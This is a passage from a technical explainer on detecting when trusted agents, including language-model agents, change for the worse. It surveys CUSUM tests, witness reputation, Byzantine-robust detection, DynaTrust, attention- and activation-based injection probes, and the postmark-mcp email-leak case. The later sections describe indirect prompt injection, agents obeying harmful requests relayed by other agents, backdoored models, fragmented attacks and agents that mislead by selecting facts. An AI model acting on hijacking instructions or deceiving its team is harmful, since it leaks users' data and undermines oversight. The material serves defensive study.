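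Honest reports can also mislead if they are old. Suppose the observer's last 20 interactions with the agent were 14 successes and 6 failures, which gives a Beta score of 0.68. A witness then truthfully reports 900 successes and 100 failures, nearly all from before the change. Combining the two records raises the score to 0.90, which almost completely hides the change. Witnesses should therefore send dated outcomes, so that the observer can put them in order and test them for a change.

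Another danger is counting the same event more than once. If three witnesses heard about one failure from the same source, and the observer counts their reports as three failures, that is enough to raise the alarm at *h* = 3. A similar problem arises when witnesses make the same mistakes, as agents built on the same language model may.

A witness can also change as suddenly as a partner can. An intruder may take over a witness with an excellent record because other agents believe its reports.

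### A test on a real rating network

*Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (Butt, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests a CUSUM on ratings that traders gave one another on the Bitcoin-OTC marketplace. The data contain 35,592 ratings of 5,881 traders, on a scale from −10 to +10. The median trader received only two ratings. About 90% of the ratings are positive, and 56% are exactly +1.

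Tests that assume measurements follow a bell curve work poorly with so many identical ratings. Butt's method reduces each rating to good or bad and runs a separate CUSUM for each trader. It uses the settings from the running example, a drop from 0.9 to 0.7 and *h* = 3. It also keeps a moving average of the ratings as a trust score. After an alarm, the score reacts three times as strongly to bad ratings and half as strongly to good ones, and it can't exceed 0.30.

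To know which traders were bad, Butt replaced 20% of them with simulated agents that followed one of eight attack strategies. Some always cheated, some were honest 70% of the time, some alternated between good and bad phases, and others gave false ratings or colluded. Butt repeated each test with ten random placements of the bad agents.

The main measure is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad agent gets a lower trust score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaged over the eight attacks, Butt's method reached 0.749, compared with 0.704 for an ordinary moving average and 0.562 for a CUSUM designed for normally distributed measurements.

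Only part of that gain comes from the alarm. Reducing the ratings to good or bad raised the moving average's AUC from 0.704 to 0.719 without any change test, and the stronger reaction after an alarm added the other 0.030. When Butt applied the same reaction to the original rating scale, the AUC fell to 0.610. The advantage was also small against agents that were honest 70% of the time, like the changed partner in the running example, with an AUC of 0.685 compared with 0.670 for the moving average.

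#### How much two ratings can reveal

Butt argues that no method that looks at each trader's ratings separately could do much better, because most traders have so few ratings. Butt measures performance by the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged agents that are really bad) and recall (the share of bad agents that are flagged). F1 is low if either one is low. For agents that are honest 70% of the time and have two ratings each, Butt puts the highest possible F1 at 0.451.

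Suppose 20% of agents are bad, and that honest agents get a bad rating 10% of the time and bad agents get one 30% of the time.

| Rule for an agent with two ratings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone | 20% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Flag anyone with at least one bad rating | 40% | 51% | 0.45 |
| Flag only agents with two bad ratings | 69% | 9% | 0.16 |

The F1 ceiling of 0.45 is correct, but the rule that reaches it flags an agent after a single bad rating. Butt's theorem uses a different rule, which flags an agent only if it is more likely bad than honest. An agent with one bad rating out of two has only a 37% chance of being bad, so the theorem's rule flags only agents with two bad ratings, and its F1 is 0.16.

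More ratings raise the ceiling considerably. The next table averages over all eight attacks, some of which are easier to detect.

| Median number of ratings | Highest possible F1 | F1 that the method achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.487 | 0.494 |
| 2 | 0.573 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.640 | 0.576 |
| 7 | 0.723 | 0.589 |
| 19 | 0.883 | 0.672 |

(The first result is slightly above its supposed maximum. Butt set the threshold separately for each group of traders, which may have flattered the method a little.)

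The study provides less evidence about sudden changes than its use of CUSUM suggests. Every simulated agent follows one strategy from start to finish, so the study mostly tests whether good agents can be sorted from bad. Even the agents that alternate between phases never build up a long honest record and then become dishonest. Butt also notes that an agent would be harder to catch if it watched its own score and cheated less when the score fell.

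Traders often have too few ratings to trigger the alarm. Two bad ratings add 2.20 to the sum, below the threshold of 3, so the median trader can't trigger it. Depending on the attack, only 19% to 59% of bad agents had enough ratings for an alarm. Among those, the median time to an alarm ranged from 3 to 18 ratings. In a market like this, the pooled reports of all a trader's customers may contain less evidence than one regular customer collects in a week.

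In one of the attacks, the bad agents gave honest traders false bad ratings, which cut the honest traders' share of positive ratings from 90% to 73%. At 73%, a CUSUM with Butt's settings rises on average even for honest traders, so it would accuse most of those who receive enough ratings.

### Judging a witness by its record

An observer can defend itself by giving more weight to witnesses who have been right before. Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, treat each report as a service that the witness provides. The witness reports how many good and bad outcomes it has had with a partner. The observer then deals with the partner directly, compares the results with the report, and rates the report's accuracy *q* between 0 and 1.

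This counts for more when the witness claimed to be more certain. Wang and colleagues measure certainty by how far the evidence moves the probability curve from its flat starting point, where every success rate is equally likely. One bad outcome gives a certainty of 0.25, and 100 bad outcomes give 0.99. A report with certainty *c* adds *c* × *q* to the witness's successes and *c* × (1 − *q*) to its failures.

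Suppose the partner then performs well ten times out of ten. A witness that had reported a single bad outcome is penalized little, because its claim was weak, while one that had reported 100 bad outcomes gets almost a full failure on its record. The observer uses that record to discount the witness's later reports, and adds up the discounted reports of several witnesses only if they are independent.

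This works best while the partner stays the same. Suppose a witness truthfully reports 90 successes in 100, and the partner changes the next day. The observer's own results now contradict the report, so the observer wrongly lowers its trust in the witness. Wang and colleagues also assume that the partner treats all agents alike. A partner that served the witness well but cheated the observer would make an honest witness seem dishonest.

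A witness's score is also slow to fall when the witness becomes unreliable. With the plain Beta score, a witness that gives 50 accurate reports and then five confident lies still scores 51/57, or 0.89. Wang and colleagues reduce this delay by discounting old reports, but the observer still can't discover each lie until after it has dealt with the partner.

Many witnesses have no useful record. Butt found that only 45.7% of the 4,814 traders who gave ratings on Bitcoin-OTC had given at least three. When Butt judged each rating against the rater's own average, the AUC was only 0.596, compared with 0.749 for the method that treated all raters alike.

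### Comparing reports on the same fact

If several agents report on the same fact at the same time, the observer can compare their reports immediately. *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (Müller, Meuser and colleagues, 2019) applies this to road traffic, where vehicles and roadside sensors share their observations. The paper notes that ordinary reputation systems react too slowly when a sensor breaks or an attacker takes over a vehicle, because they rely on past experience.

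Their method runs on a broker, a central service that passes messages between the vehicles. When reports conflict, it proceeds as follows:

1. The broker discounts each report according to its source's trust score, its age and its distance from the event.
2. It measures the conflict between each pair of reports. Conflict is high when the reports differ widely and both sources are confident.
3. It groups the reports that roughly agree, and takes the largest group as the reference.
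4. It reduces its trust in any agent whose report conflicts too strongly with the reference.

The penalty depends on the conflict. If the agent furthest from the reference has a conflict of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, it loses 60% of its trust in one step, however good its record. The group with the most agents wins, so several agents with low trust scores can overrule one with a high score. This lets the method quickly catch a trusted agent that has just changed.

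It also makes the method depend on an honest majority near the event. An attacker could try to create a majority by sending reports under several names, but the broker can identify which names belong to the same vehicle. Müller and colleagues also propose hidden observers, trusted agents that watch the road and report only when others disagree, so attackers who outnumber the visible witnesses can't be sure that nobody else is watching.

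In a simulated junction, two vehicles colluded to discredit a roadside sensor that was working correctly. They didn't know that a third vehicle was approaching. The broker could break the tie by comparing each side's reports of the third vehicle's position. With suitable settings, the attack succeeded in 5.7% to 11.7% of cases, and the broker identified at least one attacker in about 80%.

Müller and colleagues also simulated the traffic of Cologne, with 10% of the agents misbehaving. In one setting, the method flagged about 45% of the bad agents' reports and 10% of the honest agents' reports. They calculated what would happen if the broker excluded an agent whenever the method flagged every report in a batch of three. After 45 reports from each agent, the broker would have excluded 76% of the bad agents and 1.5% of the honest ones.

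That calculation treats errors as independent. On the same assumptions, the broker would continue to exclude honest agents, reaching 28% of them after 1,000 reports. A vehicle with a dirty sensor would be more likely to be excluded, because its errors would come in a row.

Comparing reports also requires that the agents observed the same thing. Two vehicles can both measure a third vehicle's position, but only the buyer and the seller know whether a parcel arrived. If one customer reports a good delivery and another reports a bad one, both may be telling the truth about different deliveries.

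### Detecting a change when some witnesses lie

Engineers call a component Byzantine if it may send any message at all, including one designed to do the most harm. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (Bayraktar and Lai, 2013) shows how badly one such witness affects a pooled CUSUM. In the paper's model, witnesses report continuous measurements, so a liar can send readings far more extreme than any honest one. The liar reports a strong change from the start, whether or not one has occurred.

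With honest witnesses, a small increase in the threshold makes false alarms much rarer. Under this attack, the sum rises steadily even before the change. The time to a false alarm therefore grows only in proportion to the threshold, as the detection delay does. Bayraktar and Lai's formulas imply that the mean time to a false alarm is always less than three times the delay. An observer that wanted 2,100 days between false alarms would have to accept a delay of at least 700 days.

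Their remedy is for the observer to act only on the second alarm. Each witness runs its own CUSUM and sends a single alarm when the CUSUM reaches the threshold, so one liar can supply at most one of the two. The detection delay then again grows with the logarithm of the mean time to false alarm, whatever the liar does and however often it changes its behaviour. With up to *M* liars, the observer waits for *M* + 1 alarms.

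This protection has a large downside. The next table applies it to the running example, with ten witnesses who each deal with the partner once a day. The last row covers the worst case, in which the liar stays silent after a change and sends an alarm when there has been none.

| Method | Detection delay (days) | Mean time to false alarm (days) |
|---|---|---|
| One observer alone, *h* = 3 | 16 | 240 |
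| Ten honest witnesses, one pooled CUSUM, *h* = 5 | 3 | 210 |
| Nine honest witnesses and one liar, second alarm, *h* = 5 | 15 | 230 |

Waiting for the second alarm is hardly better than ignoring the witnesses altogether. Fellouris and colleagues prove that when false alarms are very rare, this rule generally has the same detection delay, to a first approximation, as a single honest observer, no matter how many witnesses there are.

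They also study two rules that recover most of the benefit. A voting rule raises the alarm only when enough witnesses' sums are above the threshold at the same time. Several honest sums rarely rise together by chance, so each threshold can be much lower. The other rule, Low-Sum-CUSUM, leaves out the *M* highest sums and adds up the rest. Exaggerating has no effect because the observer discards the liar's sum. If a liar instead reports that all is well, its sum stays at zero and the observer discards an honest witness's sum in its place.

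Each liar thus costs the observer two witnesses, the liar and one honest witness. Huang, Huang and Lin (2019), in *Asymptotic Optimality in Byzantine Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, prove that no rule can avoid this loss. When false alarms are very rare, the shortest possible delay is

delay ≈ ln(mean time to false alarm) / ((honest witnesses − liars) × information per interaction)

| Liars among ten witnesses | Honest witnesses minus liars | Delay compared with one honest observer |
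|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | one-tenth |
| 1 | 8 | one-eighth |
| 2 | 6 | one-sixth |
| 3 | 4 | one-quarter |
| 4 | 2 | one-half |
| 5 | 0 | no detection possible |

The proof uses a simple attack in which the liars invent outcomes that look as if the partner had already changed, then switch to normal-looking outcomes once it does change. Each liar can be paired with an honest witness. One of the two reports good results and the other reports bad ones, and they swap when the partner changes. An observer that doesn't know which is which sees the same mixture before and after, so only the unpaired honest witnesses provide evidence of the change.

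Huang and colleagues also show that a voting rule in which each witness sends only a yes or a no, rather than its full record, reaches the same limit. This suits agents that don't want to reveal their dealings to one another.

These results hold as false alarms become extremely rare, and the best rule can differ at ordinary false-alarm rates. In simulations with one liar, Fellouris and colleagues found that the second-alarm rule was the best of the three with only two honest witnesses and the worst with more. They also mention an argument that a voting rule may work better in practice if it waits for about half of the affected witnesses instead of all of them.

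The observer must also decide in advance how many liars to allow for. All three rules can detect a change only if it affects more honest witnesses than that number, so a higher number lets more changes go undetected. If the observer allows for two liars, a partner can cheat two of the ten witnesses indefinitely, because the observer can't tell two honest complaints from two false ones. The observer can rule out lying only in its own record, so it should keep running a CUSUM on its own outcomes whatever the witnesses report.

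## Teams of language-model agents

A CUSUM on the observer's own outcomes needs a run of failures to detect a change, but a language-model agent can do its worst damage without a run of failures. These agents read emails, web pages and files as they work, and an attacker can hide instructions in any of them. When an agent follows those instructions instead of its user's, security researchers call the attack an indirect prompt injection. A single message can compromise a reliable agent this way. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) mentions a case in which one crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send internal data to an attacker without the user clicking on anything.

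The compromise can end just as quickly, because the next task may start a new conversation without the hostile text. Suppose an attacker hijacks an agent for one task in 1,000. If the agent otherwise succeeds 90% of the time, its success rate falls only to about 89.9%. No test on outcomes would find that drop in a reasonable time, yet one hijacked task may empty an account or delete a database. Even an exact estimate of the rate wouldn't show which task will be hijacked next. The observer has to examine each message, or the agent's state after reading it, before the agent acts.

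Dropping an agent at its first suspicious message is a poor rule, because honest language models also make random mistakes. If a screening program wrongly flags 2% of an honest agent's messages, the rule removes that agent after 50 messages on average.

Working in a team adds a weakness. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dark Side of LLMs* that language models carried out harmful requests from other agents after refusing the same requests from users.

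### Screening every instruction

*DynaTrust* combines a quick check on each message with a slower judgement of each agent. When one agent sends another an instruction, the system works as follows:

1. A small language model reads the instruction and estimates how risky it is. Clearly harmless instructions go straight through, and the rest go to a jury.
2. The system picks jurors from the other agents, choosing those with relevant expertise and a high enough trust score. Each juror gives the instruction a risk score and states its own confidence, both between 0 and 1. A risk score above 0.85 counts as a vote to block. The weight of the vote is the juror's trust score times its confidence.
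3. The result changes the sender's trust score, which is a Beta score with unequal steps. A safe instruction adds 1 to the sender's successes, while an unsafe one adds a much larger penalty to its failures. Both steps are bigger for sensitive tasks.
4. If the sender's score falls below 0.3, the system cuts its connections to the other agents. It then starts a copy with the same role and an empty memory.

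Suppose one juror votes to block an instruction, with a trust score of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.9. Two others vote to let it pass, with trust scores of 0.6 and 0.7 and a confidence of 0.5 each. Multiplying trust by confidence gives weights of 0.855, 0.30 and 0.35, so 57% of the weight favours blocking even though two of the three jurors voted against it.

The weights are only partly suited to this purpose. A juror's trust score reflects the instructions it has sent, which may be a poor guide to how well it judges other agents' instructions. A compromised juror that has sent nothing harmful can claim full confidence and vote with almost full weight. *DynaTrust* acknowledges that the method assumes most of the chosen jurors are honest.

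The experiments used teams of coding agents built with four software frameworks and five language models. Ordinary programming tasks outnumbered attacks by five to one, and the attacking agents behaved normally until a trigger appeared.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks flagged | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 85.4% |
| Isolate an agent at its first failed check | 94.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
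| *DynaTrust* | 92.4% | 2.2% | 84.9% |

(The first column leaves out attacks that the language models refused without help, which were about 7% of the total.)

Immediate isolation blocked slightly more attacks, but the teams completed about a fifth less work. AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each interaction separately, blocked 48.7% of attacks.

The alarms look more dependable in the experiments than they would be in normal use, because attacks were so common. With one attack for every five ordinary tasks, about 89% of the tasks that *DynaTrust* flags are real attacks. If the error rates stayed the same but there were only one attack per 1,000 tasks, that share would be 4% for *DynaTrust* and 0.6% for immediate isolation.

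#### What the trust score adds

Most of the protection came from screening messages. Without the trust score, the system still blocked between 75% and 88% of attacks, depending on the framework and the model, and 80% on average. The score did more to prevent false alarms, which averaged 6.6% without it. (One result is puzzling. The screening model alone blocked about 7% of attacks and the jury alone about 41%. It isn't clear why the two together should reach 80%, since the screening model only decides which messages the jury sees.)

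A 100-turn case study with 20 attacks shows how slowly the trust score works. The compromised agent's score dropped sharply at turns 7 and 34, partly recovered in between, and fell below 0.3 only at turn 69. Isolation would have come far too late if an earlier attack had passed the message screening and done serious harm. An agent with a score of 0.35 can do as much damage as one with a score of 0.95 unless its permissions shrink along with its score.

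The delay has the same cause as in the plain Beta score. *DynaTrust* requires only that the penalty for an unsafe instruction be much larger than 1. Suppose the penalty is 10, and the agent starts with one success and one failure. After 20 safe instructions, five unsafe ones take the score below 0.3, but after 200 safe instructions, it takes 47 unsafe ones. An agent that waits longer before its first attack can therefore make more attacks before the system isolates it. With this penalty, an agent can also stay above 0.3 in the long run if fewer than about 19% of its instructions are unsafe.

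The attacks in these experiments were also fairly easy to recognise, since they were based on AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests. An instruction to send a report to a certain address is harder to judge, because whether it is harmful depends on whose address it is. The results provide little evidence about attacks of that kind. The five language models used all date from 2025 or earlier.

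#### Judging messages by attention

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) screens messages using a language model's attention weights, without prompting a model to judge them. A language model contains many attention heads, components that set how much weight each earlier word gets as the model processes a text. In the study, untrustworthy messages received more weight than ordinary ones, and different flaws showed up in different heads.

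The A-Trust method checks whether a message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. It uses a simple classifier for each of these six flaws, trained on the attention weights of messages that had only that flaw. The system blocks a message if any of the six scores is above its limit. If the score for factual accuracy falls in an uncertain range, a second model looks the claim up with a search engine. The attention weights come from a separate model that reads the team's messages, so the observer doesn't need access to its partner's model.

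A-Trust caught 77–90% of malicious messages across four kinds of attack, but it also flagged 7–10% of the messages in tasks that the team solved correctly. Asking a language model to rate the messages caught 50–68% of the malicious ones. One attack, which rewrites messages as they pass between agents, succeeded 74–95% of the time without a defence and 14–25% of the time with A-Trust. A-Trust increased errors on ordinary tasks by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points, although the text of the paper reports a loss of accuracy below 2%.

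He et al. also keep a record for each agent and remove it if the system flags more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries. In their experiments, this rule removed every malicious agent and no honest ones. But it is suited to catching agents that attack almost all the time. Suppose an agent sends one message per query and attacks in half of them. If A-Trust flags 84% of its attacks and 8% of its other messages, it flags 46% of the total. The chance of more than 16 flags in any 20 queries is then about 1 in 2,600. A CUSUM on the same flags, designed for a rise from 8% to 46% with *h* = 5, would detect this agent after about ten queries.

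The six flaws also do not cover every harmful message. A clear, relevant and well-written instruction to send a file to the wrong person may have none of them.

Any check that looks at one message at a time can also miss an attack spread over several. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 197 works on the security of language-model teams. It describes attacks that split a harmful instruction into fragments, each of which looks harmless until an agent combines them. It also describes agents that report only true facts but select them so that the group reaches a false conclusion. To catch these attacks, an observer has to follow information from one agent to the next, but it can often see only part of the route.

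### Looking for a hijacked task inside the model

A hijacked agent's messages may look normal, so some researchers look for signs of the hijacking inside the model. As a model reads, each of its layers produces activations, which are lists of numbers that represent what it is processing. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) record the activations after the model reads the user's request and again after it reads an outside document. If the document contains an instruction rather than only information, the model's task may shift, and the difference between the two sets of activations reveals the shift.

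They trained a simple classifier on these differences, using questions paired with paragraphs of text, some of which contained an extra instruction. On six models, the classifier separated clean documents from poisoned ones with an AUC above 0.99. It recognised malicious instructions even though the training data contained none. The test doesn't use the model's output, so it can raise an alarm before the agent writes anything or takes an action.

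#### False alarms from the shape of the conversation

Later results suggest that high scores of this kind can be misleading. Kale and Vishwanath studied probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, in agents that take many steps to finish a task. Researchers usually test such probes on conversations that contain an attack. They take positive examples from just after the agent has read the hostile text and negative examples from other moments in the same conversations, so the two groups also differ in how far the conversation has gone and how much text the agent has just read.

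To see how much this matters, Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier that used only seven numbers, four for the position in the conversation and three for text lengths, without using the model's internals. Its AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00.

They then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the hostile text. They also added harmless text in the same format as the attack, and harmless instructions meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The next table gives the median share that the probes flagged across six models at their default setting. The improved probe's training data included clean twins and harmless text in the attack's format.

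| Text the agent has just read | Usual probe, familiar applications | Improved probe, familiar applications | Usual probe, new applications | Improved probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless text formatted like an attack | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

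The usual probe reacted to almost anything that resembled an attack. The improved probe raised far fewer false alarms, but in new applications it missed 42% of the plain-text attacks. An observer monitoring a new kind of task should therefore collect examples from that task before relying on a probe.

A different threshold better shows how useful the improved probe might be. Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the applications used for training. The probe then caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in familiar applications, and 82% in new ones.

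Suppose an agent reads a million tool outputs and 1% of them contain an attack. A probe that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other outputs would raise about 9,500 true alarms and 9,900 false ones. If only one output in 10,000 contained an attack, about 1% of the alarms would be true. An alarm from a probe alone would therefore be a poor reason to drop a partner, but the probe can still be good enough if its alarms only trigger a slower check by another language model, which takes about a second. Kale and Vishwanath report that the AI company Anthropic already runs probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

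#### Attackers who adapt, and models the observer can't inspect

Kale and Vishwanath didn't test attackers who know about the probe and write their text to avoid it. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) comes closer to such a test. In one of its tests, a language model repeatedly rewrote the hostile text and kept the versions that hijacked the agent. The probes still reached AUCs of 0.999 and 0.992 on two models. Under a second attack, called anti-encoding, they reached 1.000 and 0.956. The results are encouraging, but the rewriting selected text for hijacking the agent, not for evading the probe. An AUC close to 1 also needs careful reading when position and length alone can produce 0.98.

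*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports a less favourable result for a probe tested on data from sources left out of its training. At a false alarm rate of 3.5%, the probe caught 68.2% of indirect injections, while a language model judging the same texts caught 46.0%. The judge's performance depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. With one wording it caught 11% of the injections with 1.4% false alarms, and with another it caught 93% with 18.9% false alarms.

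Probes of this kind mostly detect that the agent has read a hostile instruction, which doesn't mean the agent will obey it. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a probe called BASIS that tries to separate attacks a model would resist from those that would succeed. This distinction matters to the observer because a partner that reads a hostile email and ignores it has done nothing wrong.

All these probes need a model's activations, which the observer can't see if another company runs the partner. *DriftNet* instead examines only the log of the agent's steps. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* suggests that the observer have a small open model read the same text as the partner, then run the probe on the small model's activations. Either way, the partner has to share its log or the documents it reads, and these may be confidential.

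### When a trusted tool changes

One of an agent's tools can start harming the user even when the agent's model and instructions are sound. This happened in September 2025 with postmark-mcp, a package that let AI assistants send emails through the delivery service Postmark. The package was an MCP server, a program that offers tools to a language model through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package, whose developer used the company's name without permission.

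Koi, the security company that discovered the change, reports that 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 then added one line of code, which sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's own server. The tool otherwise worked as before, sending the emails that assistants requested and reporting success. A CUSUM on these outcomes would have stayed at zero, and a Beta score would have kept rising, while the developer received copies of invoices and password resets.

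The package's 15 good versions made its record look longer than it was. Koi warns of tools that work properly for months before they change, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded this package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. An observer that counted versions without checking their dates would have mistaken two days of releases for a long history.

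The scale of the leak is also uncertain. Koi estimates that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the package. It bases this on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that a fifth were in active use. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. Koi sells protection against such packages, so it benefits if the threat looks large.

The observer could have exposed the change with a simple test: send an email to one recipient, then check the mail service's log for anyone else who received it. After the discovery, Koi advised users to search their logs for blind copies. The email test is a known-answer test, but it checks everything the tool did instead of only whether the task succeeded. For other tools, the observer might check which files they opened or which servers they contacted.

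#### Version pinning

The observer can also prevent a tool from changing without its knowledge. Many software projects accept new versions automatically. A project that accepts version 1.0.15 "or later", for example, would receive 1.0.16 the next time someone installed or updated its packages. Version pinning means accepting only 1.0.15. The project can also store a hash of the approved package, so the installer rejects a file with the same version number but different contents.

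OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records that postmark-mcp became malicious in version 1.0.16. Users who had pinned an earlier version would have avoided the leak. A pinned package changes only when the observer chooses to upgrade it, and the observer can compare the old and new versions first. In this case, the comparison would have shown a single suspicious line.

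An observer that can't review every update can wait before installing one. The database published its entry on 26 September, nine days after the malicious release, so an observer that waited two weeks would have seen the warning before installing. Waiting works only if somebody else examines the new version in the meantime. It also delays repairs to known security holes, so the observer may have to install urgent fixes sooner.

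Pinning has other limits:

- Someone who first installed postmark-mcp on 18 September could have pinned the malicious version.
- A pinned package may load other packages that the observer hasn't pinned.
- If a tool runs on its provider's server, the provider can change it whatever version the observer asks for. The observer then needs attestation or, where the service is a language model, tests for a swapped model.

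Removing a bad version from the public registry doesn't disable the copies people have installed. Koi reports that the developer deleted postmark-mcp after Koi contacted him, but that copies already on users' machines could go on sending emails to his server.

### When copies of one model change together

Agents often share a tool or a language model, so one change can affect all of them. A faulty update may make every copy of a model less reliable on the same day. A hostile document that hijacks one copy will probably hijack others that read it with similar instructions. Yang and colleagues warn that shared models, prompts and sources of information can make agents' agreement look like stronger evidence than it is.

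Suppose five agents vote on whether an instruction is safe, and each agent is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in only 0.9% of cases. Now suppose that in 5% of cases all five make the same mistake because they run on the same model, and that their other errors are independent. Each agent is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is wrong in 5.1% of cases. Adding more copies of the same model can't bring the majority's error rate below 5%.

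Running several witnesses on one model also weakens the methods for dealing with dishonest witnesses. Huang and colleagues showed that the shortest detection delay depends on the number of honest witnesses minus the number of liars. Suppose six of ten witnesses run on one model and an attacker takes control of it. The liars then outnumber the honest witnesses, so in the worst case the observer can't detect a change at all. If no model runs more than three of the ten, an attacker who controls one model leaves at least seven honest witnesses, and the shortest delay is at most a quarter of what a single honest observer would need. When deciding how many liars to allow for, the observer should therefore assume that all the witnesses on one model may become dishonest together.

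Correlation can help with detection when the partners are the ones that change. If a faulty update makes ten partners on the same model less reliable on the same day, a single CUSUM on their pooled outcomes will detect the drop much sooner than a separate CUSUM for each, as with pooled reports from witnesses. Comparing the partners with one another would not reveal the drop, since they would all have worsened by the same amount. The observer should still keep the separate tests in case only one partner changes.

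Finding a replacement is harder when the alternatives share the fault. The copy that *DynaTrust* starts after isolating an agent has an empty memory, which helps if hostile text corrupted the old one. But if an attacker has planted a backdoor in the model's weights, the copy has it too. A real alternative needs to run on a different model and preferably use different tools and sources of information. Checks that use no language model also help, such as running code against tests or comparing an email's recipients with an approved list.

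A compromised agent can also compromise others. Yang and colleagues describe attacks in which hostile instructions spread between agents through messages and shared memory, where they can keep doing harm after the original source is gone.

Existing tests provide little evidence of how well defences would work in teams whose members change. Of the 44 evaluations of team security that Yang and colleagues examined, 42 kept the same agents throughout. The other two let a team create new agents, but only in a limited way and under a single administrator. So none of the 44 covers an unknown agent that joins from another organisation, builds up a good record and then changes.

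It is also hard to tell from these evaluations how much of the danger comes from teamwork. Yang and colleagues identified 21 evaluations of attacks that could also work on a single agent, but only six compared the team with an agent working alone. Without that comparison, a successful attack on a team may show only that one of its members was easy to fool.

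## What to do after an alarm

When a CUSUM raises an alarm, the observer knows that the partner's recent results fit a lower success rate better than the old one. It doesn't know the cause, and the alarm may be false. It should therefore begin with steps that are cheap and easy to undo:

1. Hold the high-stakes tasks and let routine work continue.
2. Run a cheap second check.
3. If the check confirms the change, look for the cause.
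4. Restrict, replace or restore the partner, depending on the cause.

Suppose the alarm comes from a CUSUM with *h* = 4, which gives a false alarm about once in 730 interactions with a reliable partner. If real changes come once in 5,000 interactions, about one alarm in eight is real. A changed partner fails an extra 20% of its tasks, so after an alarm, relying on the partner adds about 25 cents to the expected loss on a $10 task and about $127 on a $5,000 task. Delaying the large task for an hour probably costs less than that, while stopping all the small ones may cost more than it saves. If the partner is a language-model agent, the observer should also hold irreversible actions, such as payments and deletions.

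### How a second check allows a lower threshold

In the earlier cost calculation, each false alarm cost $20 and the best threshold was about 6.3. Suppose the observer responds to every alarm by running 40 known-answer tests at 2.5 cents each, and starts the $20 investigation only if the partner fails eight or more. An unchanged partner fails that many 4% of the time, and a partner whose reliability has dropped to 0.7 does so 94% of the time. The average false alarm now costs $1.84 instead of $20.

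| | Full investigation at every alarm | Second check first |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold *h* | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| Detection delay (interactions) | 37 | 22 |
| False alarms per 5,000 interactions | 0.65 | 7 |
| Total cost per 5,000 interactions | $87 | $61 |

The observer gets ten times as many false alarms but detects the change 15 interactions sooner. The second check also saves human attention. With 50 partners and one interaction a day with each, the observer gets a false alarm about every 15 days, but only about one a year survives the second check.

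The second check has to use new evidence, because if chance caused the alarm, the same outcomes would trigger it again. The check also has to suit the suspected cause. An opportunist will pass 40 tests on which it has nothing to gain, so the observer should audit some of its finished high-value work instead. If a hostile document hijacked the agent for one task, the agent may pass every test in a new conversation, so the observer should examine the log of the original task.

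### Finding the cause

Comparing the partner with others, and its failures with one another, narrows down the cause.

| What the observer finds | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| All partners doing the same task have become worse | The environment, or something the partners share | Keep the partner, expect more failures, and wait or change the task |
| Only this partner has become worse, on all kinds of task | A fault | Pause the affected work until the partner is repaired |
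| The partner's software, connections or messages have changed unexpectedly | A compromise | Cut its access, replace its keys, recheck its recent work and warn others |
| Failures follow the stakes | Opportunism | Use smaller tasks, deposits and audits, or end the relationship |

Suppose the suspect has failed six of its last 20 tasks, while four other partners have together failed eight of 80 similar ones. If all five were equally reliable, the suspect would have six or more of those 14 failures about 3% of the time. But the observer picked out this partner because it did badly, and the chance that at least one of five equally reliable partners looks this bad could be as high as 16%. Results collected after the alarm avoid this problem, so the observer could also give the 40 tests to a second partner for comparison.

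If every partner has become worse and they all run on the same language model, giving the task to a partner on a different model would help show whether the model or the environment caused the decline.

Even a few outcomes can reveal a link between an agent's failures and the stakes. If five of the suspect's 20 tasks were valuable and four of its six failures fell on those five, chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong only 1.4% of the time. An overloaded partner can produce the same pattern, so the observer should also try a demanding task of little value. An overloaded partner will tend to fail that task, while an opportunist has no reason to.

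To help find the cause, the observer can also estimate the date of the change from when the CUSUM was last at zero, then look for a software update, a new owner or an outage around that time. After a compromise, it should recheck the work it has accepted since that date, along with anything the partner reported about other agents. If the cause remains unclear, it makes sense to treat the case as a compromise first. Cutting off a faulty partner's access for a day loses some business, but leaving an intruder with working keys could be disastrous.

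### Exclusion or graded permissions

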